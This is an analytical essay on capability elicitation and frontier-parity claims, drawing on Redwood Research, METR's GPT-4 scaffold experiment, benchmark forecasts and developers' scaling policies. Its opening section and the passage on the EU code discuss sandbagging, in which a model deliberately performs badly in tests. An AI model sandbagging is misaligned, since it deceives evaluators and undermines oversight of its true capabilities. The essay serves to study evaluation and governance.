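Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* "Human-bounding" elicitation is meant to establish an upper limit on what people could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. Testers stand in for those people and try to do at least as well. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation is meant to establish an upper limit on how well a model might perform if something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not. The main worry here is sandbagging, in which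 a model deliberately does badly in a test.

Claims about the frontier concern what customers and engineers can achieve with a model, so they mostly require a bound on what people can get it to do. Sandbagging would also matter, because it would lower a launch score. But Redwood Research points out that a model holding back its research ability in general would have to keep doing so while many engineers tried to train it to do better. The same argument applies to coding and mathematics, which developers work hard to improve. A model could more easily hide a narrow skill that nobody trains it to use.

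For human-bounding, the testers have to be at least as capable as the people they represent. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are more capable than them. The comparison is much less favourable for a frontier claim, because the testers represent every customer and scaffold designer. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving.

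It suggests either forecasting the improvements or repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeated tests work well for managing danger as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or restrict access when it finds a new ability. They are less useful for keeping a promise of parity, because by the time a re-test shows that a released model was ahead, competitors may already have reacted to it. A developer that wants to know before launch whether its model will later prove to be ahead needs a forecast.

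### METR's measurement with GPT-4

A developer can forecast later gains by measuring how much a determined team can improve a finished model. METR published such an experiment in March 2024. It used 195 moderately difficult tasks, including programming, repairing servers, answering research questions and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

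METR first tested the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. In a basic scaffold with two programming tools, it completed 5% of the tasks (95% interval: 3% to 7%). The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold (24% to 36%). METR then improved the scaffold around that version, adding tools for browsing, editing files, handling images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. This agent completed 38% (32% to 44%).

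OpenAI's further training added 26 points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point gain would run from roughly zero to 16 points. A larger token budget would probably not have helped, since the agents' scores had levelled off by the time they reached the limit of 500,000 tokens per task.

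METR concluded tentatively that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once a competent developer has trained it to act as an agent. This partly reassures anyone relying on launch scores, because a released model has normally had this training. But METR expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered limited methods, and it left many obvious techniques untried. The gain might also be larger on dangerous tasks, since OpenAI had probably done less to optimise the model for them.

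Other choices may have made the gains look too large. METR included some types of task only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one task of that type, which favours tasks where agents of about that strength perform differently. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

METR designed most of its elicitation improvements for GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the two models were not tested on equal terms. METR acknowledges that this may have exaggerated the gap between them. Popular scaffolds of the time, including a version of AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. An outside tester who had picked one of them would have underestimated GPT-4 and seen no sign of the error.

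### Forecasting the gain

Eli and Joel, researchers working with SaferAI, which develops quantitative assessments of AI risk, tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They extended Davidson and colleagues' survey of compute-equivalent gains, which express an improvement as a multiple of training compute, into a trend over time. They describe the resulting rates as very rough, and mainly conclude that the data are insufficient and someone needs to run experiments.

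Nobody knows how well methods for improving a trained model combine. Suppose a better prompt and a better scaffold each improve a model as much as five times more training compute would. Together they might be worth 25 times more compute if they fix unrelated weaknesses, but little more than five times if they fix the same one. With four such methods, the range runs from about 5 to 625, so a forecast that multiplies the published gains could be far too high.

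Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided this problem by forecasting benchmark scores directly. They first fitted a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of leading models to predict the best model's rating on a future date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. When they tested the method on past results for 38 models, its typical error for leading models was about 10 percentage points.

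The paper makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because the two already gave very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the paper's own simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. The low forecast uses results from 17 models in the simple scaffold, and the high forecast adds the best scores from public leaderboards.

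Enough time has passed to check these forecasts against real results.

| Forecast for SWE-bench Verified | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Best known score, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Simple scaffold reaches 90% | January 2028 | by September 2026, when Claude Opus 5 had 97.0% |
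| Best known score reaches 90% | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) | by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview had 93.9% |

The 76.8% comes from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the benchmark's team ran these tests rather than relying on the developers. According to the SWE-bench team, every model ran in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent. The 97.0% comes from Vals AI, which used the same scaffold. Of the other two scores, one appears in a list by Inside Job and the other in a list by There's An AI For That, which attributes it to Anthropic.

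The high forecast was fairly good. It was 6 points too optimistic for January 2026 but gave almost the right date for a score of 90%, if a model with restricted access counts. The low forecast was 23 points too pessimistic, more than twice the method's typical error in the earlier trial. Its date for a score of 90% in a simple scaffold was also at least 16 months too late.

The gap between the two levels of elicitation is more relevant to launch scores than either forecast is. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a 33-point gap for January 2026, and the results in the table suggest it was about 4. The bunching of scores near 100% explains little of the difference. On the logit scale, which corrects for this, the gap was 1.2 in the original data and 0.25 in the later results.

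Pimpale and colleagues had warned that training models to reason might invalidate their forecasts. Reasoning is a likely cause of the error, because it lets a model do some of the planning and checking that elaborate scaffolds used to organise. But the comparison isn't exact, because mini-SWE-agent is a different program from their simple scaffold, which stopped after 50 messages. Anthropic's 80.9% may also fall short of what a specialist scaffold could have achieved. Some models may have found published repairs online, as Liu and Han observed in their early runs, which would inflate the later scores.

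Whatever the cause, a developer that used the 29-point difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its allowance for later gains would have allowed far too much for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark. Estimates of later gains need to be based on recent models as well as a recent trend.

### Adding a margin to a launch score

More recent data come from the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers a harder programming benchmark. It compares five models' scores in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line, with the scores their developers reported. It also gives scores for OpenAI's models in Codex.

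| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure | Gain from Terminus-2 to best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not given | 53.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not given | 51.6% | 0.2 |

Whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 looks better depends on which column is used. Opus leads by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, while GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points on the developers' figures and by 1.0 point when each model's best score is used. A developer planning to release at parity with either model would first have to choose among these figures.

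The average gain in the last column is 7.7 points, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the gains vary between models, is also 7.7. Suppose a developer has a new model, A, that scores 60% in a plain scaffold on a benchmark of 500 problems, and it expects a later gain of this kind. Its best estimate of A's eventual score is

60 + 7.7 = 67.7%

The estimate is uncertain because the gain varies and because a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Combining the two gives

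√(7.7² + 2.2²) ≈ 8.0 points

If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that A's eventual score will be below 67.7 + 1.64 × 8.0, or about 81%. If the developer considers a score of 75% dangerous, there is an 18% chance that people will later get A to score above that level, even though its launch score of 60% looks safe.

Parity requires a different calculation, because A's later lead also depends on how much a rival, B, gains. If both models launch at 60% and have the same expected gain, the expected lead is zero. But the uncertainty remains, and its size depends on whether the same methods help both models. The standard deviation of the difference between the gains is

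√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2*ρ*σ_Aσ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two gains and *ρ* is their correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the gains always rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The table includes the uncertainty in both launch scores.

| Assumption | Expected later lead of A | 95% range | Chance that A ends up at least 5 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
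| Gains unrelated (*ρ* = 0) | 0 | −22 to +22 | 33% |
| Gains mostly shared (*ρ* = 0.8) | 0 | −11 to +11 | 19% |
| B's scaffold already tuned, so only A improves | +7.7 | −9 to +24 | 63% |

To be 95% confident that A would not end up more than 5 points ahead, A's developer would have to launch it about 5 points behind B if the gains are mostly shared, or about 14 points behind if they are unrelated. In the last row, where B's developer did its tuning before launch and A's did not, A would have to launch about 16 points behind. Equal launch scores are therefore weak evidence of lasting parity unless both models have had similar work.

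These figures depend on five models from two companies, and the correlation values are only illustrations. The bell curve also fits poorly, because a tester can always go back to the old set-up and so never has to accept a lower score. Two of the five models gained almost nothing and two gained at least 15 points, so the average doesn't describe any of them well. The many null results in controlled comparisons suggest that a developer should expect a smaller gain if it launches with a well-tuned scaffold.

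The developer can reduce the uncertainty by tuning scaffolds for both models before the launch. But if it has promised not to lead, the promise is easier to keep when it finds fewer improvements in its own model and more in its rivals'. A company that tests its own model lightly and its rivals' thoroughly can report parity for a model that is ahead.

### Anthropic's rules on elicitation

Developers already have written policies on capabilities that tests might miss, but these policies mainly concern danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests its models for catastrophic risks and decides on safeguards. The first version, from September 2023, called for new evaluations every three months, elicitation using 1% of compute, and a sixfold buffer to leave room for further scaling between a tested model and a dangerous threshold.

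Anthropic found these rules hard to follow. In its review of the first year, it acknowledged that some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. But even a developer with a formal policy and full access to its own model had left out methods that were well known by then.

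The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, or six months of accumulated improvements to elicitation and other post-training methods. The six-month rule is the closest the policy comes to requiring a new assessment of a model whose weights have not changed. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months because frequent deadlines led to rushed elicitation. It also replaced the fixed numbers for compute and buffers with general requirements to match the effort expected of potential attackers and to estimate informally how further research would raise the model's scores. These rules lasted through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

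Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 as Version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The report must include evidence about capabilities, and Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. But the required contents include no standard for elicitation, and better scaffolds no longer trigger a new assessment by themselves. Regular reports could still reveal a later gain in a released model, depending on how thoroughly Anthropic tests for it.

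The new version also covers the case where Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. The company will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross that threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to such automation.

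The policy does not promise parity, since Anthropic may lead by any amount below that threshold, and by more if it can make a strong enough safety argument. It gives no number for a significant lead and no method for measuring one. Because the rule requires clear evidence, it does not apply when the comparison is uncertain. Benchmark scores alone would rarely be clear enough, given a plausible range of 11 points in either direction. They also cover only models that testers can use, whereas the rule depends on what competitors will soon develop.

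The rule may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The filing seems to bring the first condition closer to being met, but it does not show whether competitors are also close.

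### The European code and AISI's practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about elicitation. The European Commission received the code in July 2025, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that may pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting scaffolds, tools and inference budgets or by fine-tuning. This elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could do, and it must also match the conditions in which signatories expect people to use the model. Signatories must also guard against sandbagging.

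Under the code, a signatory has to update its report on a model if later gains from new tools, a larger inference budget or further training undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, it has to provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

AISI uses a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Before the main experiment, its researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot. They fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They record the methods that fail as well as those that succeed, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Such records would help offset the tendency for published gains to be the striking ones.

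AISI varies how much help it gives a model according to the assumed attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. It also suggests that heavily eliciting a current model may be an efficient way to forecast what later models will do, but warns that existing methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A method's effect on one model is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect on a rival when a developer compares them at launch.

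### How far these rules apply to parity

A developer can check whether its model crosses a danger threshold by testing that model alone, because the threshold is a fixed level. Checking a claim of parity also requires knowing how other models perform. If a new scaffold raises every model's score by 10 points, they may all become dangerous while their order stays the same.

In a test for danger, overestimating a model is usually the safe mistake. A developer that has promised not to lead should also estimate its own model generously, but it should estimate its rivals conservatively, because overestimating a rival could lead it to release a model that is ahead. It can test rivals only through the access that their developers sell, so it may be unable to fine-tune them or test versions that don't refuse requests. Its estimates of rivals will therefore tend to be too low, which is the safer error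 in this case.

The requirement to match likely attackers would become a requirement to match what customers could do with a stated budget. Re-testing also carries over, provided the developer includes the rivals that were available at launch. But Claude Fable 5.2's measured lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index lasted little more than a week, so a check after six months would help show whether a company had kept its word but would do almost nothing to prevent a race.

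It is also unclear whether anyone intended the policy to replace an older promise. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees calling the scaling policy an explicit commitment, in contrast to any vague promises about not advancing capabilities. If that account is right, the policy is the better guide to what the company had formally agreed to do, but people who had heard the earlier assurances were not necessarily wrong to rely on them.

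Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company has more power to raise safety standards across the industry but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei proposes laws that would limit the pace of development, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans its own framework on the subject. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can pause releases like this without first working out whether its next model is ahead.

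## Whether a frontier judgment must count capability not yet drawn out

A developer that keeps releasing models and wants to stay level with its rivals has to decide what to compare. It could use only the scores that people have already achieved, or it could also try to count what people will get from each model later. The argument for counting later gains has four premises:

1. Developers hold back at the frontier to avoid the effects of making more capable AI available.
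2. Those effects depend on what people can get a model to do, not on its launch score.
3. People can sometimes improve a released model more than they can improve its rivals.
4. A developer can estimate how much more, or leave a margin for it.

If all four are true, a developer can't judge a release to be at parity without accounting for capability that nobody has drawn out yet.

### What holding back is meant to prevent

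One objection is that a developer should ask how dangerous its model is and ignore its rivals. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reports asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly said no, and that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably ahead when it came out. The commenter's own understanding was that Anthropic decides whether to deploy a model by the harm it could cause, regardless of what other companies have released. Otherwise each company could excuse a risky release by pointing to someone else's.

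A limit on danger also covers a case that parity misses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assessed an OpenAI model before its release in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They warn that a series of releases could push the frontier to dangerous levels without any single model making a clear jump. If developers treat a two-point lead as parity, ten such releases can raise the frontier by 20 points.

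But a limit on danger doesn't prevent racing, because even a harmless model can lead competitors to rush out models that may be harmful. A developer that worries about both needs to know how dangerous its model is and how it compares with others.

### Competitors react to what they can see

People who objected to the release of Claude 3 in 2024 often said that it was bad for "race dynamics". Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, argued that this phrase combined several effects. To release its next model three months earlier, Riggs reasoned, OpenAI would have to save time on safety testing or product development, since it would hardly shorten the training if it needed a model better than Claude 3. It might also move future staff and computing from safety research to capabilities. Riggs thought that Claude 3 probably wouldn't bring OpenAI's releases forward, but that OpenAI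 might invest less in safety than it would have with a larger lead.

Someone replied to Riggs that people now thought Claude was better than ChatGPT, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not let that last. In another discussion, someone guessed that Claude 3 would lead OpenAI to release its next generation about three months sooner. Someone else thought the release was not very dangerous, but only because the benchmark comparison was misleading and the real lead was small.

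That last view assumes that competitors respond to a model's real ability. If they respond to its reputation, a misleading lead does as much harm as a real one, at least until they test the model themselves. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3, but that doesn't settle the matter because nobody knows when it would otherwise have come out.

OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3 is a later and more detailed example. Google released the model in November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, attributes Google's momentum to strong benchmark results and to an audience that had grown to 650 million monthly users. Altman moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. In Riggs's terms, the resources came at least partly from other products,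 and Goldman does not mention cuts to safety work.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that OpenAI had been building the model for many months and that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. The model must have existed before the code red, even though its release looks like a hurried answer to Google. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing.

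The same problem affects a case from 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored higher at release on a composite index than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and took first place. No public evidence supports some commentators' suspicion that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Nobody can train a leading model in a few days, so Kimi K3 affected the release date at most.

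In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) examined ratings of 422 models on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed. If a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in one category than in another, its next model tended to gain 4.8 points more there. Developers may have been competing for published ratings, or they may simply have been fixing obvious faults, since the gains were associated more with a developer's own weak categories than with unusually strong rivals. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the improvement.

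Some experimental evidence also suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the most robust predictor was whether the opponent had just chosen it. The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis, and the effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. This is suggestive evidence about people playing a short game and weaker evidence about companies.

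Race pressure seems to depend mainly on scores, reputation and user numbers, and capability that nobody has found adds to none of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of companies that agree to slow down, contains a similar delay, because a company can see its rival's private progress only after deployment. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the agreement.

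When a released model has hidden ability, even its developer can't see the lead, and so can't deliberately exploit it. Competitors won't react to the lead until someone publishes a much better result, but then they have the same reason to respond as they would to a new model, unless they have already overtaken it. Leads can be as brief as Claude Fable 5.2's, so a hidden lead that emerges after six months will often be over models that their developers have since replaced. A developer worried only about racing should therefore count the gains that people are likely to find within the first weeks or months, and can mostly ignore later ones.

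### Attackers and customers use what they can reach

The claim that effects depend on reachable capability is much stronger for misuse, because a model's low launch score does not limit what an attacker with a better scaffold can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the route to causing harm as a ladder. Every would-be attacker already has some of the rungs, and an AI model may supply more. CSIS wants evaluators to ask how a model changes a credible route to harm, as well as how it scores on set tasks.

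The comparison with rivals still matters. If model B already gives attackers a capability, releasing model A adds little for an attacker who can use B. But the developer has to compare what attackers can get from A with what they can get from B. The developer would exaggerate the harm by comparing A's best performance with B's launch score, and could miss it by comparing the two launch scores.

What people can get from a model also depends on who they are. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, recommend asking what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, because the model's maximum capability is increasingly hard to determine. Their paper, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes gains that a developer has no way to test, such as those a government could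 get by combining a model with classified data or restricted equipment. These gains matter for a few powerful users, but a developer can't reasonably include them in an estimate of what the general public can get from the model.

Economic effects depend on what customers can do at a price they will pay, and on whether they can get the model at all. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Reputation probably matters too. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled about 70% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Customers may have chosen those models for their ratings, or the ratings may reflect strengths that customers noticed for themselves.

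| Effect of a release | What it mainly depends on | When untapped capability starts to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | published scores, reputation, number of users | when someone draws it out and competitors notice |
| Misuse | what attackers can get from the model that they can't get elsewhere | as soon as one attacker finds it, perhaps in secret |
| Economic effects | what customers can do, at what price, and whether the service has room for them | gradually, as customers learn to use it |

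A release could therefore give attackers something new even if the developer is right that it put no new pressure on competitors.

### Gains that rivals share

If a better scaffold helps every model equally, the developer doesn't need to know about it to judge parity. Later gains might even reduce a lead, because a weaker model can catch up by using more compute on each question. Goemans and colleagues cite a method of combining many attempts that let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, match OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

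But they expect elaborate systems, with many tools and several copies of a model working together, to help strong models more than weak ones. They also note that most systems built on leading models don't advance the frontier. The evidence on rankings is also mixed. Changing the scaffold often reorders models with similar scores, but usually not models with very different scores.

It is tempting to conclude that the differences cancel out, because a model released at parity is as likely to end up behind as ahead. That is true of its average position, but the frontier is the highest score, and a release that ends up behind doesn't lower it. Suppose A and B launch level, and the later difference between them follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*. On average, A then raises the eventual best score by

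*σ*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*σ*

The rough estimates in the previous section imply that *σ* is about 5.8 points if most gains are shared and 11.3 if they are unrelated. An exactly level release would then be expected to raise the eventual frontier by 2.3 points in the first case and 4.5 in the second. These amounts are small for a single release and come from data on only five models, but they show that a level release can still have an effect, even if nobody favours either model.

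### A strict rule would forbid every release

The most damaging objection to counting hidden capability is that no test can show a model has none. Willison (2023) quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying a week after GPT-4's release that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do, and that people would discover it together over the coming years. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about outside testing, saying that the UK's AISI appeared to have only shallow access to that model before its release and could easily have missed something.

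More access would reduce the problem but not remove it. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question, partly because a model might do best with strategies that human demonstrations wouldn't teach it. No developer could prove that its model has no hidden lead, even if the model were far behind on every known test. Requiring that proof would ban all releases, and anyone who wants such a ban should argue for it directly.

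The fourth premise requires a developer only to estimate, not prove, what competent people could get from the model within a stated time and budget. OpenAI has done something close to this. Before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it asked whether the release would significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities among open models, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

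Wallace and colleagues tried to answer this question by training the model further to maximize its scores on tests related to biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an expert adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The extra training helped considerably in biology, although part of the gain came from the model no longer refusing questions. It made little difference in cybersecurity, where no other method they tried added more than four points.

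They then compared the results with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The specially trained model generally did best in biology, but usually by a small margin. On a set of outside tests, it led DeepSeek's model by about three to five points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do but would not substantially advance the frontier.

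OpenAI did not give the rival models this training because it lacked the capacity to do so for each one. The omission strengthens the case that gpt-oss-120b was not ahead, though it would be a serious flaw in an attempt to prove that it was. Most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss-120b, so a rival that still matched it was probably at least as capable, and its remaining leads might have shrunk if the rivals had had the same training.

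This makes the fourth premise more practical than it first appears. A developer that has promised not to lead can spend most of its effort drawing out its own model's capability, because underestimating rivals is the safer error. If its model comes out ahead, the test is inconclusive, and the developer has to draw out more of the rival models' capability or hold the release back.

### Gains that other people make

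Even if a developer should count some later gains, it may not be responsible for all of them. A useful test is what would have happened if the developer had not released the model.

Suppose a scaffold works with any model and raises both A and B from 60% to 75%. Without A, people would have used the scaffold with B, and the best available score would still be 75%. A's release therefore added nothing to the frontier, although A's score rose by 15 points. If A's developer wrote and published the scaffold, it advanced the frontier by doing that, not by releasing the model.

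There is an exception when the new model helps write the scaffold. Qian and colleagues found that a scaffold written by a strong model can greatly improve a weaker model. If nobody could have written such a scaffold without A, A's release raised the frontier even though A and B remain tied. A test that compares the two models in the same scaffold would miss this.

The developer's responsibility is clearest when it built the scaffold and trained the model to work in it. Suppose A reaches 75% in that scaffold, while B reaches at most 62% in any scaffold people can find. Without A, the best score would be 62%, so its release added 13 points. The developer knew about the scaffold and controlled when customers got it, so it should count the gain from A's release, even if it first publishes only a score from a plain scaffold and releases its own scaffold a month later.

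An outsider's discovery months after release is harder to judge. The outsider needed the released model to make the discovery, but the model should be compared with the best alternative available on the day of the discovery. If A rises to 75% after six months and a newer rival already scores 78%, the discovery didn't advance the frontier. If the best rival scores 70%, A is now five points ahead, though its developer may have had no way to foresee this.

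Goemans and colleagues argue that when an outside company's system makes a model much more capable, that company is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risks, because it knows what the system does and who uses it. They accept that regulators would struggle to pick out the few important systems from the many ordinary ones. The original developer can help by publishing detailed accounts of its tests and their limits. It can't hand over all responsibility, though, because someone who anonymously posts a scaffold online can't manage the consequences, and others can copy the method freely.

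Responsibility also changes once the developer learns of the discovery. A company that serves the model on its own computers can still choose whether to keep offering it, so it is responsible for what it does from then on, even if it is not to blame for missing the gain at launch.

### Is unused capability accumulating?

Some people think released models contain far more untapped capability than developers assume. A post on LessWrong argues that companies train new models faster than anyone can study the current ones, which builds up an "overhang" of abilities that existing models have but nobody uses. When GPT-3 came out, people had not yet discovered most of what they now know it can do. Newer models get more attention, but companies still put most of their effort into the next one. The author expects that the overhang would be much smaller if developers started a new model only after getting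 everything they could from the last.

The main worry is about safety limits. If companies plan to stop when tests show a dangerous ability, a model may already be well past that point when a test first detects it. People also tend to treat unknown abilities as if they didn't exist, so they mostly err by underestimating what models can do.

Several commenters disagreed. One thought that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out abilities that users once had to find by prompting. As a rough upper limit, this commenter proposed assuming that with better elicitation a model could do as well on messy real-world work as it already does on the kinds of task it was trained on. Very large inference budgets might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months, but the cost would make them impractical.

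Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, against 74% with a better set-up. On this view, waiting six months for the next model improves results more than years of work on scaffolds. A third commenter asked for an example of something useful that current models could do with better elicitation but didn't. The author replied that being unable to name one proves little, since nobody three years earlier could have listed what people now do with models. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test. One commenter suggested the better question of whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best available elicitation.

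Later results support each side on different kinds of task. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between a simple scaffold and the best known score has become small, but on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better with its developer's memory features than without them. Developers seem to have drawn out much of the available capability in work they train for heavily, and less of it elsewhere. One commenter suggested that the gap could grow again as models become more advanced and current elicitation methods stop working well on them.

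If the author is right, tests for danger need larger margins. But an overhang that every model shares doesn't change their order, so it doesn't show that any particular release was ahead.

The overhang also gives some people a reason to draw capability out sooner. A 2023 essay on the same forum compares neglected work on AI agents to dry tinder, because if few people improve agents now, a later burst of investment could produce sudden progress. The essay's guess is that speeding up progress by a day through better agents gives back about half a day later, when time to prepare will be more valuable. If so, users who quickly find what a released model can do may be doing some good, and part of the harm from an undetected lead comes from the delay in finding it.

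*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* also argues that agents are relatively safe because they work in steps that people can follow. One commenter agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall but doubted this part, expecting developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks instead of relying on visible steps. Developers have since moved a long way in that direction, which weakens the safety argument but not the one about timing.

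### Four standards for judging a release

A developer that accepts some duty to count later gains still needs a rule it can apply. It could compare launch scores, compare models under matched elicitation at launch, require a margin on top of matched elicitation, or release the model and review the comparison after a fixed period, such as six months. The table shows each rule applied to models A and B, which both launch at 60%. A's developer doesn't know which of the three outcomes it will get.

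| Standard | Both later reach 75% | A reaches 75%, B only 62% | A reaches 75%, B reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch score | allows A, rightly | allows A, wrongly | allows A, rightly |
| Matched elicitation at launch | allows A, rightly | stops A only if testers already have the scaffold | allows A, rightly |
| Matched elicitation plus a margin | stops A needlessly | stops A, rightly | stops A needlessly |
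| Review after six months | allows A and confirms parity | allows A, then finds a 13-point lead | allows A and finds it behind |

Comparing launch scores takes almost no effort, but it can't distinguish the three outcomes and is easy to manipulate. A developer can publish its own model's score from a plain scaffold and keep the better scaffold for later. Raman and colleagues list research showing that people can also manipulate public leaderboards, for instance by rigging votes or choosing strategically which models to enter. These tricks usually make a model look better, but a developer that has promised not to lead has an incentive to make its model look worse in its policy documents. It may want to convince critics that the model isn't ahead while customers believe it is.

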